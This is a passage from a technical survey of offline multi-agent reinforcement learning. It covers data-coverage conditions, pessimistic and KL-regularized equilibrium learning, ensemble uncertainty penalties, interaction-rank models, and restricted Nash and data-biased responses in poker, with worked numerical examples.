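All these formulas contain the number of states, so they are useless for games too large to list. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, replace the list of states with $d$ known features of each combination, written $\phi(s,a,b)$. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The data then have to cover the relevant directions in feature space instead of every relevant combination. The uncertainty about a combination is proportional to

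$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a,b)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(s,a,b)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{t} \phi_t \phi_t^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the recorded combinations at that step and $I$ is the identity matrix. A combination that never occurred can have low uncertainty if the recorded ones determine its features.

For instance, suppose the learner knows that the payoff in Cui and Du's example is the sum of one number that depends on its own action and another that depends on the other agent's. The three recorded payoffs then determine the fourth, which is 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5. The equilibrium would be $(a_2, b_1)$, and the learner would find it without seeing that combination in the data.

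But neither original game has this structure. If a learner wrongly assumed it, the learner would recommend $(a_2, b_1)$ in both games, with a NashConv of 0.25 in each. The assumption supplies information missing from the data, so the recommendation is reliable only if the assumption holds.

Zhong and colleagues show that data covering only the equilibrium aren't enough in this setting either. Their condition, low *relative uncertainty*, again concerns the equilibrium and all one-sided deviations from it. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the game.

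Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) extended the theory to general classes of functions, which can include neural networks. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, list the method's error as proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, the same rate as for a single agent. They also note that the method relies on an "optimization oracle", a procedure assumed to find the best function in the class. No such procedure exists for neural networks in general, so the result is more useful for judging how much data is enough than for learning from that data.

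### Why some methods need uniform coverage

Li and colleagues run equilibrium algorithms on a neural-network model of the game, and they say that their method needs uniform coverage. Their method relies on the model's predictions everywhere, whereas the methods above with weaker requirements penalize combinations that are poorly observed in the data.

A small zero-sum game shows why this matters:

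| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |

Here $(a_1, b_1)$ is an equilibrium, and a dataset with every combination except $(a_2, b_2)$ gives unilateral coverage. Suppose a model predicts a payoff of 0.8 for the missing combination. In the model, $a_2$ is never worse than $a_1$ and sometimes better, so an equilibrium algorithm may well choose it. In the real game, the other agent can then play $b_2$, which gives the learner 0.

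A pessimistic learner would value the missing combination $(a_2, b_2)$ at 0 and choose $a_1$, while the other agent, also pessimistic, would value it at 1 and choose $b_1$. The pair $(a_1, b_1)$ is a true equilibrium, even though the dataset doesn't include $(a_2, b_2)$.

Uniform coverage guarantees that the dataset contains some data on every combination a trusting method might evaluate. A particular game may require less, since a wrong value for $(a_2, b_2)$ would do no harm if $a_1$ and $b_1$ were strictly better replies to each other than the alternatives. But without uniform coverage, the user has to assume that wrong values for the unvisited combinations are harmless.

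### Can anyone check unilateral coverage?

Chen and Zhang object that unilateral coverage is circular. The condition refers to deviations from the equilibrium, so one has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are enough to find it. They call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". The problem is worse in games that aren't zero-sum, which can have several equilibria with different values.

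The objection applies to checking the condition, not to running the algorithms. Pessimistic Nash value iteration doesn't need $C^*$ or the equilibrium as input. The same difficulty arises in the single-agent theory, which has its own $C^*$.

After computing $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$, the learner can also use the data to bound the pair's NashConv. Let $\overline V$ be the value of the high version of the game. With high probability, $\hat\mu$ guarantees the learner at least $\underline V$ and $\hat\nu$ holds any learner to at most $\overline V$, so the pair's NashConv is at most $\overline V - \underline V$.

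In Cui and Du's example with unlimited data, the low version sets the missing payoff to 0 and has the value 0.25, while the high version sets it to 1 and has the value 0.75. The algorithm recommends $a_1$ and $b_2$ and reports a possible NashConv of 0.5, which is the actual NashConv in both games. This is worse than the 0.25 from randomizing equally, because pessimism chooses the policy with the best guarantee the data support for each agent, and these policies don't necessarily minimize NashConv. The user can still tell from the large difference between the two values that important data are missing. However, the penalties in the proofs are conservative, so in practice the difference may remain large even when the policies are good.

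Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, propose a condition that users can check in advance. It replaces the unknown equilibrium with a known *reference policy* for each player, which can be the policy that generated the data. The data must cover every joint policy in which one player deviates from its reference policy and the rest follow theirs.

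Their method also changes the goal to finding an equilibrium of a modified game, which penalizes players for moving away from the reference policy (*KL regularization*). A larger value of the parameter $\eta$ makes the penalty weaker. In the modified game, the statistical error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes only twice as much data.

This approach has several costs:

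- The error bound contains the factor $e^{\eta(m-1)}$ for $m$ players. Take the serving game, scored 1 for winning the point and 0 for losing it, against an opponent who leans to the backhand 70% of the time. A forehand serve is worth 0.7 and a backhand serve 0.3. With a 50:50 reference policy, the modified best response serves to the forehand 99% of the time only if $\eta$ is about 11.5. For two players, the factor is then about 100,000.
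- If the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, the condition requires the data to cover every joint action, which amounts to uniform coverage. If the reference policy leaves an action out, the learner can never play that action.
- The results cover only games with a single decision.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the $1/n$ rate to games with many steps. But its result again requires the data to cover deviations from an equilibrium, this time of the modified game, so it has the same circularity.

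Their theorem also has a condition on $\eta$ that is very hard to meet. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\eta + \ln(1/\alpha) \le \frac{1}{4H^2}.$$

The right side is at most 0.25. But if the reference policy ever randomizes between two actions, $\alpha$ is at most 0.5, so $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is at least 0.69. As stated, the theorem therefore applies only to reference policies that never randomize, and the regularization forces the learner to copy such a policy exactly. This line of work still lacks a coverage condition for games with many steps that is both useful and possible to check in advance.

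### Copying equilibrium play

If the recorded players were already playing an equilibrium, the learner might copy them. This is *imitation learning*, and its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, uses the recorded action frequencies $N(s,a)/N(s)$ as the policy. It needs no rewards. In states that never occur in the record, the policy usually chooses at random.

A learner that copies the recorded play can match its value exactly and still have large regret. Suppose the learner first chooses between Safe, which ends the game with a payoff of 0.2, and Risky, after which the other agent picks one of ten replies. One reply gives the learner 0, and the other nine give 1. In equilibrium, the other agent would answer Risky with the reply that gives 0, so the learner always plays Safe.

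A record of this equilibrium contains only plays of Safe, so a clone of the other agent has no data on how to reply to Risky. It replies at random and is correct 10% of the time. When the two clones play each other, the learner still plays Safe and earns 0.2, as in the record. But it could earn 0.9 by switching to Risky, so its regret is 0.7. A longer record wouldn't help, because expert play never reaches the state that determines whether switching would increase the learner's payoff.

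Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, credit Tang and colleagues (2024) with first showing that errors in states outside the data can cause regret that grows in proportion to the length of the game. Tang and colleagues show that behavioural cloning works if equilibrium play visits every state with some minimum probability. They also give two algorithms with better guarantees, but their computation grows exponentially with the number of states.

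Freihaut and colleagues replace the minimum probability with a *deviation coefficient*. Let $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the share of time that play under $\mu$ and $\nu$ spends in state $s$, and let $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$ be the recorded equilibrium. For cloned policies $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$, the coefficient is

$$C(\hat\mu, \hat\nu) = \max_{\mu \in BR(\hat\nu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu,\nu^*}(s)}{d^{\mu^*,\nu^*}(s)} + \max_{\nu \in BR(\hat\mu)} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu^*,\nu}(s)}{d^{\mu^*,\nu^*}(s)}.$$

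Here $BR(\hat\nu)$ is the set of best responses to $\hat\nu$. The coefficient is large when a best response to one of the clones leads to states that are rare in the record. Unlike unilateral coverage, it considers only best responses and not every possible deviation. Freihaut and colleagues prove that NashConv is at most

$$C(\hat\mu, \hat\nu)\, \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{S A_{\max} \ln^2(2S/\delta)}{N}}$$

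with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $A_{\max}$ is the larger action count and $N$ is the number of recorded games. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the square of the coefficient.

In the Safe/Risky game the coefficient is infinite, because the best response to the cloned opponent is Risky and the state that follows Risky never occurs in the data. Using the cloned policies matters, because with the true equilibrium policies the coefficient would be only 2, its lowest possible value. The two versions differ in this game however much data there is, because the clone keeps choosing at random after Risky. Freihaut and colleagues state, however, that the two versions agree when the data are unlimited.

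Freihaut and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond cloning to any algorithm that learns from a fixed record of equilibrium play. For each such algorithm, there is a zero-sum game in which its expected NashConv is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the transition probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' earlier example, a learner that knew the transitions could steer back to states in the data, but in the newer example it can't.

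As a remedy, they propose asking the experts how they would act in states that the learner chooses. One of their algorithms does this without a coverage condition. In a test on the game from their proof, it reduced NashConv where cloning failed completely. When the deviation coefficient was finite, however, cloning could be more efficient. To halve the error, cloning needs about 4 times as much data, while the new algorithm's guarantee requires 256 times as many questions. A version that can call a procedure that computes exact best responses requires 16 times as many. An offline learner can't ask questions, so if its dataset contains only equilibrium play, it needs evidence about deviations from another source.

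## Limiting errors where the data are thin

A learner can't fill the gaps in a fixed dataset, but it can limit how much they affect its policy. Most methods lower the estimated value of poorly observed actions. Others keep the learner close to a known policy or use a simpler model that needs less data.

### Subtracting a confidence width

*Pessimistic value iteration* is the ordinary backward pass with one extra step. Before taking the maximum, the learner lowers each action's estimated value by a *confidence width* $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, the amount by which the estimate could plausibly be too high:

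$$\underline Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{0,\ \hat r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \underline V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a)\Big\}.$$

When rewards are never negative, no policy can earn less than 0, so the formula keeps every value at or above 0, however large the penalty.

For the final actions of the Left/Right game, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)} = \sqrt{1.844/n}$ after $n$ observations. Take the sparse record of 1,000 episodes with a single visit to Right, on which $y$ happened to score 1:

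| Final action | Observations | Average score | Width | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | about 500 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| $a_2$ | about 500 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| $x$ | 0 | none | unlimited | 0 |
| $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 0 |

Plain value iteration would choose Right then $y$, which has a true value of 0.1. The pessimistic learner goes Left and plays $a_1$, which earns 0.6, but it never finds $x$, which is worth 0.9. A million episodes from the same recorded policy would raise the pessimistic value of $y$ to about 0.06 and leave that of $x$ at 0.

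The width in the table is meant for a single estimate. Value iteration compares many estimates, so the widths have to hold for all of them at once. For $M$ estimates, the learner replaces $\ln 40$ with $\ln(40M)$. Covering 10,000 estimates makes each width only about 1.9 times as large.

Pessimism does little harm when the data cover every action well. In the record of random play, each final action occurs about 250 times, so every value falls by the same 0.086 and the learner still chooses Right then $x$. Pessimism does more harm when the counts are uneven. With 500 plays of $a_1$ in the record, the learner needs about 15 plays of $x$ before it prefers $x$, whereas plain value iteration would usually switch after one. A pessimistic learner with only five plays of $x$ therefore misses a gain of 0.3 that plain value iteration would probably have achieved. Yan and colleagues prove, however,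 that this caution doesn't slow learning in the worst case, where their pessimistic method has the best possible rate at every sample size.

### Why a two-player game needs two estimates

Against a fixed opponent, the learner needs only one pessimistic value for each action. Computing an equilibrium also requires finding a policy for the other agent, and in a zero-sum game a low estimate of the learner's payoff is a high estimate of the other agent's.

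Suppose that B could also stand in the middle to receive serve, but has never done so. To be cautious, A assumes that it would lose every such point. If B used the same table of values, standing in the middle would look like a certain win, and B would always do it. To be cautious, B should instead assume that A would win every such point. No single number can be cautious for both players, so pessimistic Nash value iteration keeps a low value and a high value for each combination of actions.

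The method of Zhong and colleagues does the same. Keeping both values roughly doubles the computation, but needs no extra data.

### Penalizing disagreement between models

In a large game, counts give no useful widths. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks that learn the same game from the same record but start from different random weights. Where the record has many examples, the networks should learn similar answers. Where it has few, each network fills the gap in its own way. The learner measures their disagreement $u(s,a)$ and maximizes a penalized reward:

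$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

For games, Nguyen and Wellman take the largest difference between any two networks' reward predictions, summed over the $n$ players:

$$u(s,a) = \max_{j,k} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\hat r_i^{\,j}(s,a) - \hat r_i^{\,k}(s,a)\big|.$$

Here $a$ is the joint action, and $j$ and $k$ index the networks. Suppose three networks predict that a short serve, which A has never tried, earns A 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points, and earns B the negative of each. The average prediction for A is 0.5, and the disagreement is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so A would stick with its usual serve if that earned more.

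The idea of penalizing a learned model in this way became popular through two single-agent methods from 2020. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward. They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the return in the penalized model is a lower bound on the real return. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

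$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge \max_{\pi}\big\{V^{\pi} - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi)\big\},$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted value of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model. The learner therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

The theoretical $\lambda$ is far too large to use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so a transition error of 1% lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the entire maximum reward. Yu and colleagues instead let the user choose $\lambda$, and their $u$ is not proven to bound the error.

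*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead. If the method can't establish that the model is accurate at some state and action, the simulated game moves to a halt state, where the learner receives a large negative reward from then on. With unlimited data, the remaining bound on the learner's loss is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, where $T$ is the time at which the best response first reaches such a state and action. If that happens immediately, as when the best response opens with an unfamiliar serve, the bound is the full range of possible returns and guarantees nothing. If it happens after 500 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is less than 1% of that range, so the threshold does little harm.

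### What disagreement measures

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), disagreement is meant to measure uncertainty caused by limited data, not randomness that no amount of data would remove. The original MOPO penalty doesn't separate the two. Each of its networks predicts how widely the outcome will vary, and the penalty is the largest of these predictions.

This distinction matters in games because the other agent may randomize on purpose. If B leans to the backhand 70% of the time, the result of a forehand serve varies even if the record contains a million such serves. In an absorbed model, a penalty on predicted variation would make this well-understood serve look risky. A penalty on disagreement would shrink as the networks converged on the same prediction.

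But disagreement can also be small when the data are thin. In the sparse Left/Right record, every network can fit the single lucky $y$ exactly, so they may all predict a score of 1 and show no disagreement, whereas the count-based width for the same action was 1.36. One remedy is to train each network on a different random resample of the record. Each resample leaves out any given episode about 37% of the time, so with five networks there is about a 90% chance that at least one is trained without the lucky result. That network may then predict a different score, but this isn't guaranteed.

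Networks can also give similar values to an action that never occurs in the data. If a longer record shows that Right nearly always ends badly, all the networks may give $x$ a low value too, because $x$ and $y$ follow the same state. Their estimates would all be near 0.1, when $x$ is worth 0.9.

Disagreement can reveal that a whole task is unfamiliar, but using it to rank individual predictions by their likely error is harder. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average disagreement was 13 times as large on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones in one simulated robot environment, and four times as large in another. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when actions were random.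 A best response may well need actions that the recorded policies would rarely choose, and this evidence suggests that disagreement is least reliable as a warning for such actions.

A correct ranking of errors doesn't give their size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Over 100 simulated steps, disagreement between the networks ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of errors fell within the spread between the networks, compared with the 68% that would have if the spread were a correctly sized standard deviation.

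One cause Singh found is that the five networks share most of their layers, so differences between their predictions can come only from information that those layers keep. Another is that the program feeds the average prediction back to every network after each step, which stops their differences from building up. When each network continued from its own predictions instead, coverage rose to 33%. Singh studied one robot and one dataset and didn't train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wrong scale would worsen a learned policy. A larger $\lambda$ could correct a constant error in scale, but not one that grows with the number of steps.

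*MOPO* also gives some evidence on whether a penalty hurts performance when the data are good. Yu and colleagues tested their method with and without the penalty on 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, using a scale on which 0 is random play and 100 is expert play. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of them. The exception was a dataset of a one-legged hopping robot, in which half the data came from a fully trained policy. There the method scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while simply copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. But scores varied widely between runs, and on a similar dataset for a two-legged running robot the penalty raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3. So the penalty doesn't always hurt when the data are good, but anyone training on expert data should check whether copying does better.

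A learner trained with a penalty can still go beyond the behaviour in the record. In another test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a robot learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while the method averaged 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. The networks had learned enough about the robot's physics to predict movements outside the record. The rules of a game may allow similar generalization, but another agent's reaction to an unfamiliar move may not follow any such pattern.

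### Staying close to a reference policy

Unlike confidence widths and ensembles, KL regularization doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. In each state, it charges the learner $1/\eta$ times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

A larger $\eta$ makes departures cheaper. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy under this charge is

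$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\, \hat Q(s,a)},$$

where $\hat Q$ includes any later charges. An action that the reference rarely takes remains rare unless its estimated value is much higher than the alternatives.

The table below applies this to the Left/Right game, with the recorded policy as the reference. The sparse record contains the single lucky $y$, and the other contains unlimited random play.

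| Method | Chance of going Right, sparse record | True return, sparse record | True return, unlimited random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\eta = 1$ | 0.2% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| KL, $\eta = 10$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| KL, $\eta = 20$ | 85% | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Pessimistic value iteration | 0% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With a small $\eta$, the learner mostly ignores the lucky result, but it also makes little use of the good evidence that $a_1$ beats $a_2$. With a large $\eta$, it uses both the lucky result and the good evidence. The learner earns at most about 0.55 on the sparse record with any $\eta$, because the penalty depends only on how far it moves from the reference, not on how much evidence supports the move.

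The last column shows the drawback of the KL penalty when the data are good. Confidence widths shrink as the record grows, but the KL penalty stays the same unless the user raises $\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, the learner would get 0.58 instead of 0.9 no matter how much data it had. This matters less if the reference policy is strong, since the learner has less reason to depart from it.

### A faster rate for a different equilibrium

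KL regularization achieves its fast $1/n$ error rate without explicit pessimism. For two-player zero-sum Markov games with unilateral coverage, Chen, Zhang and colleagues work backward through the game, estimating values by regression and solving the regularized game in each state, without subtracting a confidence width. Their practical version replaces the exact solution with $T$ rounds of gradual policy updates by both players. This adds an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, which more computation can reduce.

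The faster rate comes from the smoothness of the regularized problem. Regularization makes the policy change only in proportion to the error in the estimated values, which is about $1/\sqrt n$, whereas without it a tiny error can make the learner switch actions. Because the regularized objective levels off at its maximum, the loss near the best policy grows with the square of the change in policy, so it is about $1/n$.

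Chen and Zhang prove the same rate for single-decision games that have any number of players and needn't be zero-sum, assuming that their coverage condition based on the reference policies holds and that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one. Their method needs a procedure that finds an exact Nash equilibrium, which may be infeasible in large games, so they also offer a more practical method that finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players and no player gains by committing to a different action before seeing it. This method's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n + 1/T$.

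All these rates measure the distance from the equilibrium of the regularized game, which can be far from an equilibrium of the original game. In the serving game, for example, the reference can be the recorded play, in which A serves to the forehand 10% of the time and B leans to the backhand 70% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, the regularized equilibrium has A serving to the forehand 30% of the time and B leaning to the backhand 84% of the time. In the original game, these strategies have a NashConv of about 1.08, out of a maximum of 2. With $\eta = 10$, the two frequencies are 52% and 56%, close to the true equilibrium of 50% each, and NashConv falls to about 0.14.

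Raising $\eta$ brings the two equilibria closer together, but it weakens the guarantees. If $\alpha$ is the smallest probability that the reference gives any action, then in a single-decision game each player's real regret at the regularized equilibrium is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)/\eta$. To lower this bound to 0.1 when $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta$ must be about 23. The exponential factor in Chen and Zhang's error bound is here $e^{\eta m}$ for $m$ players, which is about $10^{20}$ at that $\eta$ with two players. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

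### Assuming that few agents interact at once

When many agents play, the number of joint actions is so large that most never occur in the record. Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, deal with this by assuming that rewards have a low *interaction rank*. A reward has rank $K$ if it is a sum of terms that each involve the agent itself and at most $K-1$ others. For rank 2,

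$$r_i(a_1, \ldots, a_N) = g_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} g_{ij}(a_i, a_j).$$

If a shop's profit depends on separate comparisons of its price with each rival's, its reward has rank 2. To predict that profit when all the shops change their prices at once, the learner needs data on each pair of prices, but not on the full combination.

If each agent's new policy makes some actions up to $C$ times as likely as they were in the data, the average squared error can grow by a factor of $C^N$ for an arbitrary reward function of $N$ agents' actions. Zhan and colleagues prove that for a reward function of rank $K$, the factor is at most about $(2(N-1))^{2(K-1)}\, C^K$. With 50 agents and $C = 2$, the factor is about $10^{15}$ for an arbitrary reward function and at most about 38,000 for one of rank 2. With three agents, the corresponding factors are 8 and 64, so the theorem gives no advantage. With two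 agents, every possible reward function has rank at most 2, so assuming rank 2 doesn't help a learner facing a single opponent.

Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on a game with 50 agents, in which each agent's reward was a sum of products of its own action with each agent's action. Of three reward models trained on random play, the rank-2 model gave policies closest to equilibrium. A model of the full joint action did worse, and a rank-1 model, which depends only on the agent's own action, did worst. Rank-1 models are common when agents can keep playing, because they can be refitted as the other agents change. An offline learner can't refit, and a model that is too simple stays wrong however good the data are.

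The guarantees also need a lot of data. For games with many steps, the required number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3K+2}$, so halving the error with $K = 2$ takes 256 times as much data. The theorem assumes that each agent's state depends only on its own actions. That might hold for robots working in separate areas, but not for table tennis, where every shot changes the opponent's position.

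### Choosing the rank from the record

The usual way to choose between models is to compare their errors on recorded games that they weren't trained on. This can favour a model that is too simple. Suppose two players each choose between actions 0 and 1, and choose 1 independently with probability $p$. If a model omits a payoff of $c$ that occurs only when both choose 1, its average squared error on the recorded games is $c^2p^2$. If the first player switches to always choosing 1, the error becomes $c^2p$, which is $1/p$ times as large, or ten times as large when $p = 0.1$.

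Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, propose a method called SIRV that tests models on such deviations. It works as follows:

1. Split the record in half. On the first half, fit a model of each rank and compute a coarse correlated equilibrium from each model.
2. Mix each equilibrium equally with the recorded play. List these mixtures, together with every version in which one player switches to a single fixed action.
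3. Reweight the second half of the record to estimate every model's error on every item in the list, with confidence intervals.
4. Choose the lowest rank whose worst plausible error is within a small tolerance of the best.

SIRV makes no choice if an item includes an action combination that the recorded policy never plays, or if the intervals are too wide. This is reasonable because Wang, Cao and Tang construct a rank-1 game and a rank-2 game that produce identical records when one player never takes a certain action, so no test on those records can tell the games apart better than chance. SIRV also requires the probabilities with which the recorded players acted, which many records don't include.

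In tests on three-player games with two actions each, SIRV selected a rank in 92% of the cases where the record had the necessary support, and never selected one where it didn't. Wang, Cao and Tang compared it with the ordinary test, which they also used whenever SIRV selected no rank. In games of rank 1 and 2, the two methods gave equally exploitable policies. In games of rank 3, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the most any player could gain by deviating was on average 0.005 lower with SIRV than with the ordinary test. The average reduction was 0.014 when the payoffs were unevenly noisy and the methods could select only rank 1 or 2 although the true game had rank 3. SIRV did better in 49% of those games and worse in 26%.

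These gains are small. Using the reweighted errors without confidence intervals produced a larger reduction in the gain from deviating, about 0.010 in the rank-3 games, but it gives no guarantee about the chosen policy. SIRV provides one, an upper limit on what any player could gain by deviating. The median limit was 0.27, and the true gain was typically less than a third of the limit. When the data are good, SIRV's drawbacks are that it sets aside half the record for testing and usually overstates how exploitable the chosen policy is.

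## Hedging against what the other agent might do off the record

In many games, including poker, the learner already knows the rules or can simulate them, and only the other agent's behaviour is uncertain. The learner then doesn't need penalties for uncertainty about the rules. In situations the dataset doesn't cover, it can work out how much the other agent could hurt it and choose a policy that limits the damage.

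### Mixing the model with a hostile opponent

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the *restricted Nash response*. The learner assumes that the other agent follows the estimated model $\hat\sigma_{-i}$ with probability $p$, and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the learner. In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner therefore solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\Big[\,p\; u_i(\pi_i, \hat\sigma_{-i}) + (1-p)\, \min_{\nu} u_i(\pi_i, \nu)\Big],$$

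where $\nu$ is any policy of the other agent. If $p = 0$, the model drops out and the result is an equilibrium strategy. If $p = 1$, the result is a plain best response to the model.

In the serving game, the model has B leaning to the backhand 70% of the time. Always serving to the forehand earns A 0.4 against the model and −1 against a B who anticipates it. If $p$ is the probability that B plays as modeled, A should do this only when $0.4p > 1-p$, or $p$ above about 0.71. Below that, A should serve each way half the time. In poker the change is more gradual, because the opponent has many weaknesses and each becomes worth exploiting at a different $p$.

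A strategy's *exploitability* is the amount by which its worst-case return falls below the equilibrium value. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response $\pi_i$. Such a strategy would score higher in the formula above, which contradicts the choice of $\pi_i$.

A cruder hedge is to toss a coin before each game and play either the best response or an equilibrium strategy. This is much riskier than a restricted response, because a best response to a nearly perfect opponent takes large risks for tiny gains. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compared the two hedges in Leduc poker with the same estimated model and $p = 0.5$. The coin toss was exploitable for 2.04 chips per hand, and the restricted response was exploitable for 0.15.

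Johanson and colleagues tested their method on full two-player limit Texas hold'em. They computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven programs, setting $p$ so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand in their simplified game. Then they played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy. Four of the targets show the pattern, in millibets won per hand:

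| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

A60 is a very weak player, but every best response designed for another program lost to it. The restricted responses gave up much of the gain against the weakest programs but won on average. The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56, so hedging didn't always beat ignoring the opponent.

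### Setting the trust at each decision point

The models in those tests typically came from 5 million hands. With less data, the restricted Nash response overfits. When Johanson and Bowling used it against Orange, raising $p$ eventually lowered the real winnings, even with a million games. With fewer than about 100,000 games, a higher $p$ made the strategy do worse than an equilibrium strategy, which isn't designed to exploit anyone.

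The trouble is that a single $p$ treats the model as equally reliable everywhere, although a record may contain thousands of examples of an opening decision and none of a late one. Johanson and Bowling proposed the *data-biased response*, which gives each decision point $s$ its own confidence $c(s)$. The assumed opponent plays

$$c(s)\,\hat\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\nu(b \mid s),$$

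and the learner computes an equilibrium of the game against this partly free opponent. Where the record has no observations, $c(s) = 0$ and the opponent can do anything, so the model needs no default action. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for setting the confidence after $n$ observations, each with an upper limit $c_{\max}$:

| Rule | Confidence after $n$ observations | Overfits with a million games? |
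|---|---|---|
| 1-Step | $c_{\max}$ from the first observation | Yes |
| 10-Step | 0 below ten observations, then $c_{\max}$ | No |
| 0–10 Linear | $c_{\max}\, n/10$, up to $c_{\max}$ | No |
| 1-Curve | $c_{\max}\, n/(n+1)$ | No |

The last three rules didn't overfit even with $c_{\max} = 1$.

The sparse Left/Right record shows why the number of recorded visits matters. Suppose the other agent played $v$ on the only recorded visit to Right, so the model predicts $v$ every time. A restricted Nash response with $p = 0.9$ values Right then $y$ at 0.9 and Left then $a_1$ at 0.54. It therefore goes Right and plays $y$, which is really worth 0.1. The linear rule with $c_{\max} = 1$ gives the model a confidence of 0.1 at Right. The assumed opponent can then limit the learner to 0.5 there, so the learner goes Left and earns 0.6. With about seven typical visits to Right in the record, the learner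 would instead go Right, play $x$ and earn 0.9.

Johanson and Bowling tested the linear rule on records of 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million games. With 100 or 1,000 games, the strategies gained very little over an equilibrium strategy, but they became only marginally more exploitable as long as $c_{\max}$ was below 1. Winnings grew with the number of games but reached at most 20 millibets per game, compared with the 28 that a perfect counter-strategy could win from Orange. The method also produced useful results from self-play data, although games against Probe worked better.

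The curve rule has a Bayesian interpretation. Johanson and Bowling prove that a confidence of $n/(n+s)$, where $s$ is now a constant, gives the best worst-case result over all Dirichlet priors with at most $s$ imaginary observations at each decision point. The learner therefore only has to choose $s$, the maximum weight of the prior, rather than a specific prior.

All these rules need a count of how often the opponent faced each decision. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* points out that the learner may not have this count if the opponent's cards stay hidden.

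### Counter-strategies in large games

A program playing a large game can't compute a whole counter-strategy in advance, so it usually looks a few moves ahead during play and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Earlier versions of the restricted Nash response for such games assumed that both players would play perfectly beyond those positions, so they couldn't exploit the opponent's later mistakes.

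*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) removes this assumption. When the search reaches its limit, each player picks one of a few complete strategies for the rest of the game. In the branch where the opponent follows the model, the program instead uses the model's later behaviour and estimates the result by sampling.

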